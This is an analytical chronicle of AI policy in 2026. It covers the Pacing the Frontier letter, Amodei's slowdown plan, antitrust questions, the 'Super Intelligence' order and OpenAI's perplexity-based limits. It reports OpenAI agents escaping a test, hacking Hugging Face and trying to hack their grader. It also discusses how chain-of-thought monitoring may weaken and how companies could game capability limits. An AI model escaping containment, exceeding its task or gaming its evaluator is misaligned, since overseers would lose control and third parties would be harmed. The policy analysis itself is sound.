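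No test separates the two meanings, so Altman's statement is hard to refute. The public would have learned more from a claim about how long the same research takes OpenAI with and without its models.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August the feud between Altman and Musk affected programmers who used Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI models from several developers, including OpenAI. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

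OpenAI explained that it could not "be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". Reuters reported that OpenAI also accused X of breaking a contract with it after Musk took over X. OpenAI had to decide quickly because its agreement with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", and repeated his accusation that Altman and Brockman had stolen a non-profit. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who now worked for SpaceX, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

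OpenAI's reason is plausible, since few companies would trust a customer whose owner had just sued them for $150 billion. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because its models were making a competitor's product more attractive. Hess (2026) noted in *OpenAI to pull its models from Cursor* that both companies wanted to sell AI to businesses. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show which reason mattered more.

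Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was by then paying SpaceX for computing power, so each company was helping the other compete. OpenAI's decision may have strengthened Anthropic more than it weakened Musk, because programmers who lost access to OpenAI's models could switch to Claude without leaving Cursor.

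## Calls for a slowdown and an official new name, July to October 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace, though none had said how slow. Critics replied that a slowdown would help China or protect the biggest companies from competition, and a group of chatbot subscribers went to court to argue that it was illegal. By the end of September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

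### What the companies' staff asked for

The signatories asked the US government to back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow all of them together.

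A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. It includes 267 people who signed anonymously. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). One estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, is that about one in ten of Anthropic's employees signed, one in thirty of OpenAI's and one in fifty of Google DeepMind's.

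The signatories were a small minority, but many were senior. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Sutskever. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that Musk's company was the only leading developer conspicuously missing.

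Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. OpenAI's endorsement was more cautious than Anthropic's and said the need to slow down would come "at some point in the future". Since both companies endorsed the letter, it is good evidence of what two fierce competitors were willing to say, but it does little to show that employees disagreed with their employers.

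Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the letter far too mild. The letter opens by saying that a much better future with AI is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, but begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could make possible. He also doubted that security measures would hold back self-improving machines.

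Zvi agreed that the risks were worse than the letter implied but defended its vagueness, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. That also limits what the signatures mean, since a researcher could sign and keep working on more capable models without contradiction.

### Amodei's three steps

In early September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the July letter while working at Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay that set out a plan for what the letter had requested.

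In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that recursive self-improvement, which he believed had begun around that summer, was making progress drastically faster. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for one another and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

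He also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

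Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
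2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR is a non-profit with no such power.

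Evaluators do not slow development by themselves. In the plan, they mainly let each company check what its rivals are doing, and whether that is enough depends on why the companies race. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Checks could help if the companies lack only that assurance, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by racing even if it knew the other had slowed down.

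Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If the company that races alone gets 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. A company that learns from an evaluator that its rival has slowed down then learns only that this is a good time to speed up. Only a penalty, or the threat that the rival will race again, would change its decision. If the company that races alone gets only 2, because the danger reduces the value of winning, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does too. Each then needs only assurance that the other is slowing down, which evaluators could provide.

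Hassabis described the second situation in January, when he said he would support a pause if all his competitors paused. Martin gives reasons to fear the first. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. A company gains more by racing alone when investors place a higher value on speed.

### What the other executives promised

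Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, and three of his rivals had endorsed it by 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk was the first, sharing the essay within about an hour and writing "Dario is right". His endorsement surprised people who follow the industry, although he had signed the 2023 letter and had warned about AI for years.

Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added "we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post in full. In an interview released that day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. In June, OpenAI had already been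 considering a delay for financial reasons, so safety may not have been the only motive.

Altman later said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring models and proving them safe has significant costs. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had called for mandatory national safety requirements and international methods for "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

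By late July, according to Zvi, Altman had said in a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with its models' behaviour. In September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models, later citing a "real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check that claim, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have achieved in the meantime, and a company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to exaggerate. Still, stopping work is better evidence of concern than agreeing with an essay. The pause also weakens the claim, common among supporters of the July letter, that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone, since OpenAI evidently could, at least briefly.

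Hassabis wrote that Amodei's direction was right but that "the details need working through", and he did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The body would develop tests for dangers to national security, and the industry would probably have to pay for it.

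Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators, but did not say Microsoft would admit them. He insisted that no "handful of entities" should control the effort and that other companies, countries and universities should also take part. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim but criticised Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person, which he thought made AI more dangerous.

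In an interview that summer, Musk had suggested that competitors, rather than officials, review each other's new models for a week or two before release. He argued that officials lack the technical knowledge, while rivals have it and also have an incentive to keep one another honest. But rivals also have an incentive to find fault, and Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June had shown how much a rival's findings can hurt a developer, even when the rival probably doesn't mean to.

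| Executive | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Promise in reply to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators |
| Musk, SpaceX | Agreed | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | None |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed it, if control is broad | None |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed it | None |

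Two of the industry leaders vowed to let outsiders watch, and the others agreed only that someone should act. Berkowitz's description of the day as the one when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves" therefore goes too far, though Berkowitz also cautioned that they had yet to agree on what oversight and "slow" mean. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

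Zuckerberg was the only head of a major American developer to clearly oppose coordination. He wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, and that the threat of "significant liability" already pushes companies to prevent harm. That threat is much weaker for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Others at Meta were more worried than he was. Its chief scientist and at least 61 colleagues had signed the July letter. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later warned against a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

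### The argument about China

The main argument against a slowdown was that China would not join it. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, spent that Saturday promoting this view. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour) or a political trick before the November elections. President Trump also made the argument about China, and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI.

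Amodei had already conceded part of this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This limits his plan more than he acknowledged.

If American companies were seven months ahead and worked at half speed, a Chinese competitor at full speed would catch up after 14 months. The Americans would have made seven months' worth of progress in that time and gained seven months for safety work. They could slow down less and for longer, but the total delay could not exceed seven months. The best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones in the autumn of 2026. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would therefore probably require either a much larger lead or an agreement with China, the hardest of his three steps.

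The limit might be looser than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models, so they would slow down too if the leader did. Chip export controls, which Anthropic supports, could lengthen the lead.

Altman answered on moral rather than strategic grounds that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". There is also a strategic case for his answer, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't direct. The argument about China assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will control it, and OpenAI had just lost control of a group of its own agents. Competition with China is a good reason to limit how long a slowdown lasts, but a poor reason to reject one while the United States is ahead.

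### Market forces and motives

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would probably lose sales in a slowdown, said no new laws or regulations were needed because "the market forces are already there." He argued that companies could innovate and be safe at the same time, and that each should pace itself until it is confident that it has something the market will appreciate.

Customers do punish bad products, as Huang says, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test of a model that was not on sale, and the victim was another company. Markets are poor at preventing harm to third parties, which is the usual reason for safety laws in other industries. Investors also discouraged caution that month by selling AI stocks at the mere prospect of more of it.

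Other critics accepted the danger but distrusted the people proposing a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. The company was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei was sincere, Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under Amodei's direction.

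The writer Cory Doctorow went further and argued that the companies fear competition more than their own products. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down by the same amount, because it keeps its lead. Rules that require expensive testing are also harder on a newcomer with 50 employees than on a company with thousands. And if the leaders really believed their products might kill people, they could stop making them.

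A wish to protect Anthropic's lead would explain Amodei's essay, but not why Altman and Musk, who were behind or level with him, agreed within hours. All three may have wanted to keep out newcomers and Chinese open models. Berkowitz suggested that they also shared a political motive, since voluntary restraint could help their companies avoid harsher laws. Members of Congress were pressing for action before the elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

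The staff letter is harder for Doctorow to explain. Many of its signatories were researchers with little say in business strategy. Zvi quotes one of them, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". These researchers could still be wrong about the danger, and most of them own or hope to own shares in their employers.

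Motive matters less if the rules are good. A rule meant to keep out competitors would apply to small companies or open models and leave the leaders free to continue, while one meant for safety would bind the largest developers first and have somebody independent enforce it. Embedded evaluators look more like a safety rule, since they burden the leaders but not start-ups without frontier models. A limit on the rate of progress could be either, depending on who sets it.

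### Why an agreement might be illegal

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slower development was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest examples. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake less bread, customers pay more or go without. Chatbot subscribers pay for a service that keeps improving, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers get less for the same money.

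A good purpose does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule against competitive bidding, which the engineers defended by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court ruled that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. Developers who agreed among themselves to slow down for the sake of humanity would be making a similar argument.

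The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, which is difficult. Companies may do the same thing at the same time, and even praise each other for it, as long as each decides for itself. Altman was stating an opinion when he wrote that he agreed with Amodei. The only promise both companies made was to admit evaluators, which does not limit what either of them sells. So the case looks weak against what the executives said that Saturday. It would be much stronger against the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree on limits to their rate of progress.

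The law therefore permits a company to slow down alone, but companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust action. The signatories of the July letter said competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They probably had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share methods for testing models at little legal risk, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would need legal protection.

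Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question about a formal exemption opposed one and preferred guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Guidance would identify the kinds of cooperation the government does not intend to prosecute. It would not stop private customers, such as the plaintiffs in September, from suing.

Legally, the safest course would be for the government to set the limit itself. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and they may lobby together for one even if it reduces competition. This may be one reason the July signatories addressed their letter to Washington rather than to one another's employers.

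### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and they signed an accord with the administration (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei had asked for government support to limit the rate of progress two and a half weeks earlier, but the accord is not a law, and the companies still faced no such limit.

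On the same day, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By then he had been promoting the new name for at least a week, and Croxton (2026) had noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that it was already a technical term.

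The order renames "artificial intelligence" without changing its definition in federal law. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An email spam filter meets this definition, so for federal agencies it has counted as Super Intelligence since 29 September. People give the filter the goal of keeping out junk, and it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them.

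In the order, the White House justified the name with the much bolder claim that today's frontier systems do far more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". That claim is about the best models, but the definition covers all models, so a reader who sees only the name cannot tell which group an agency means.

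The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley took this as a sign that federal legislation might change. The deadline was 28 November. If the adviser met it, the draft had attracted no public notice by early December.

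Agencies mostly complied, but not consistently. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its project to strengthen the supply of AI hardware, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Trump said anyone who still used the old term was "the enemy". In December he conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

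California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

Musk took up the name more eagerly than the other executives and planned to rename SpaceXAI "SpaceXSI". The new name would be accurate under the federal definition, which Grok already met.

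The order makes it unclear what a company means when it claims to have built superintelligence. A spam filter would qualify under the government's definition, while Bostrom's requires a system far better than the best human experts at nearly everything. The written terms differ only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same. An investor who hears an executive say "our super intelligence" on an earnings call can't tell which one the executive means, and the executive doesn't have to say. Even Giella's article, which explains the difference, has "superintelligence rebrand" in its headline.

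Companies had stretched the word before, as Meta did with "personal superintelligence", but critics could then object that they were misusing it. Now a company can answer that it is following the government's usage. The order's definition could also complicate efforts to restrict superintelligence, which Sanders wants to ban and on which OpenAI proposed its own limits in November. If Congress adopted that definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover nearly every piece of AI software in the country. A narrower law would have to specify which abilities it covers, and the companies had mostly avoided specifying them when they promised to build superintelligence.

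## OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence, October to December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI agreed that AI development should slow down, and in November it proposed a way to decide when. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers accept common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores. Eight days later Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, using "superintelligence" in something close to its strict sense. The proposal set no initial limit and provided for no inspector or penalty, and perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.

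### Three endgames

In mid-October Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The industry had discussed these ideas, but OpenAI had not adopted them as plans. The most detailed account available is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, which relays The Information's report for a Chinese news site and attributes the descriptions to two unnamed people.

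Altman leaned towards an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The AI version would enforce safety standards, and every country with frontier developers would have to cooperate. This plan would change OpenAI's business the least, since the company would stay independent and keep selling its models under inspection.

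He named another plan after Demis Hassabis, who suggested about ten years ago that AI should have something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The main companies would merge, or at least pool their results, and supply new models to participating countries.

The remaining plan was named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its new wealth to take computing power away from all the others or, in The Information's headline, "melt" their GPUs. Altman called this obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness. The name is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky's 2022 essay used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an act might have to be to stop others from building a deadly AI, and said he would not recommend it.

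Some employees took the "Eliezer" plan as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to several of its leading figures. They were guessing at what Altman meant, and their guess is not evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which plan to promote. He conceded that both the agency and the merger needed large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime.

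Much of this dated from May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for a body like the IAEA that could inspect superintelligence systems, require audits and track computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". The three also suggested that governments might fold existing efforts into one project, or that developers might agree to cap how much frontier AI improves each year.

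The IAEA can't punish a state that breaks the rules. It reports the state to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, and nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. An AI agency that worked the same way could embarrass either government but not compel it.

### Limits that loosen over time

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, Brockman and the company, grants that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but proposes two principles for rules that all developers would share. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become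 more capable.

The case for a limit applies to well-aligned systems as well as those with bad aims. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage saying that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If such a system ran a country's economy well, for reasons that no economist could follow, people could still switch it off but could not judge whether they should. In June 2025 Altman proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but by November 2026 he no longer thought that alignment would be enough.

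Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing, this commitment applies even if OpenAI is ahead. But a company can always say that its design keeps people in control, so the commitment means little until someone else can judge whether that is true.

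They argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious developers would not fall behind, and cited what OpenAI lost by pausing in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The post does propose that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

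OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, gives some idea of what "sufficient safeguards" might mean. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants have to make them. OpenAI wanted safety cases to cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents, but called the full standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Developers would therefore have to rely on weaker proof to pass the early thresholds than is required in aviation or nuclear power.

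The clause about human capabilities could also undo the limit. If it counts what people can do with the help of AI, every better model raises the limit for the next one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the post's title, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is accurate about the version of 30 November, but too harsh on the principle, which could still be given numerical limits.

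### How perplexity works

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model over trillions of tokens until it gives higher probabilities to the ones that follow in the text. This produces a base model, which the developer then teaches in post-training to answer questions, reason step by step and use tools.

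Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a test text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693, which average 1.213. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is exp(1.213), or about 3.36, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

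Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict. Understanding a proof, for instance, helps a model predict its next line. He therefore thinks that the pace of AI as a whole depends mainly on progress in prediction, and wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

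Perplexity doesn't measure ability relative to people, though, which is what their limits are supposed to depend on. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so on perplexity alone, AI passed people years ago. Someone would have to decide by other means how far ahead of people each score puts a model.

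### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 typically assigns the right token a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.69 assigns it 50%.

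Progress between those scores was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and another in a model OpenAI had not released. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes this as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains.

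The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores do not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but doesn't rule it out.

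Developers also can't tell from a score what a model can do. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he thinks developers may not yet be testing for them. This uncertainty makes it hard to choose a limit, but it is also a reason to have one, because a developer that can't foresee a model's abilities has a stronger case for stopping before it builds the model.

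Monitoring provides a better argument for using perplexity than the comparison with IQ does. Developers now monitor models largely by reading the reasoning that the models write down before they act. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds, falling perplexity is a sign that this kind of monitoring is about to get worse. Under Pachocki's proposed condition, which fits this argument well, developers would commit to not crossing a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read written reasoning.

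### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Perplexity is an average per token, and each company has its own tokenizer, so two equally good models can have different perplexities. Suppose two companies' models both have one bit of uncertainty per byte of a text, which is like guessing one coin toss for every byte. If the first company's tokens average 4 bytes, its model has 4 bits of uncertainty per token and a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. If the second company's tokens average 5 bytes, its model has a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32.

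Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. He still objected that a company trying in good faith to reach a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

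The employees were right about the arithmetic. Dividing a model's total uncertainty by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens gives both companies in the example a score of 1. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis*, a guide to an open AI project's software, describes how to do this. Each model processes the same documents with its own tokenizer, and the software spreads the loss on each token over that token's bytes. Taylor and McCoy tested a similar correction on 19 models in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and found that tokenizers significantly affected the uncorrected scores.

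Choosing the text is harder. A model that has memorised a text might give every token a probability of 99%, for a perplexity of 1.01, without being any cleverer. OpenAI can test its own models well on its private code, because it can keep the test files out of training. Rivals can't use the same test unless OpenAI gives them the code, and then they could train on it. Using text written after all the models finished training avoids the problem, as long as someone keeps collecting new text.

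*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that even on a fair test of prediction, the model with the better (lower) perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, two models might answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 45% every time, so it gets them all wrong, but its perplexity is only 2.2. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and one in a million on the tenth. It gets nine right, but its perplexity is 4.0 because the one confident mistake outweighs the nine correct answers. Real base models seldom differ this strangely, but a company near a limit would have a reason to build ones that do.

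### What a limit would leave free

A limit on perplexity covers the base model but not what a developer does with it afterwards. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go beyond GPT-4's score, they could still have made the whole shift to reasoning models and built something about as capable as GPT-5.2. The score also stays the same when a company lets a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or runs a thousand copies of it on one problem.

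On 30 November, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He used Epoch AI's general index of ability to compare 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ability rose by 6.9 points a year among models whose base models had equal perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models. Post-training and other advances therefore delivered about 52% of the usual pace (plausible range 35% to 75%) without any improvement in perplexity.

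Ivanov is unsure whether closed models behave in the same way. If they do, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would move people and chips into post-training. His results were similar whether he tested the models on code or on other text, which partly answers Ord's further complaint that newer models are trained more heavily on code.

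Companies could also cheat by making their models score worse. They had a reason to show their best scores when they competed for the top of Chatbot Arena in 2025, but a limit would give them a reason to show their worst. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but could be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious method might be to train a model to give one token in a hundred a millionth of the proper probability, then correct for this afterwards. That would add about 0.14 to its log-perplexity, nearly half the distance from GPT-3.5 to the range that worries Pachocki. An inspector would probably notice this if they could see the training, but might miss it if they saw only the final score.

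Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that any limit on finished models would let developers keep finding better methods, so models' abilities would jump when the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. This resembles the "overhang" of chips that Altman warned about in 2023. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred a limit on perplexity to one on computing power because much of the recent progress comes from getting more out of each chip.

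| Rule | What a developer may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on perplexity | Build a base model with a better score | Improve post-training, let models reason for longer, find new methods |
| Cap on computing power | Use more than a set amount | Train more efficiently |
| Waiting period, proposed by Amodei | Use a new model for AI research at once | Continue the research with its previous model |

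### Whether rivals could keep the agreement

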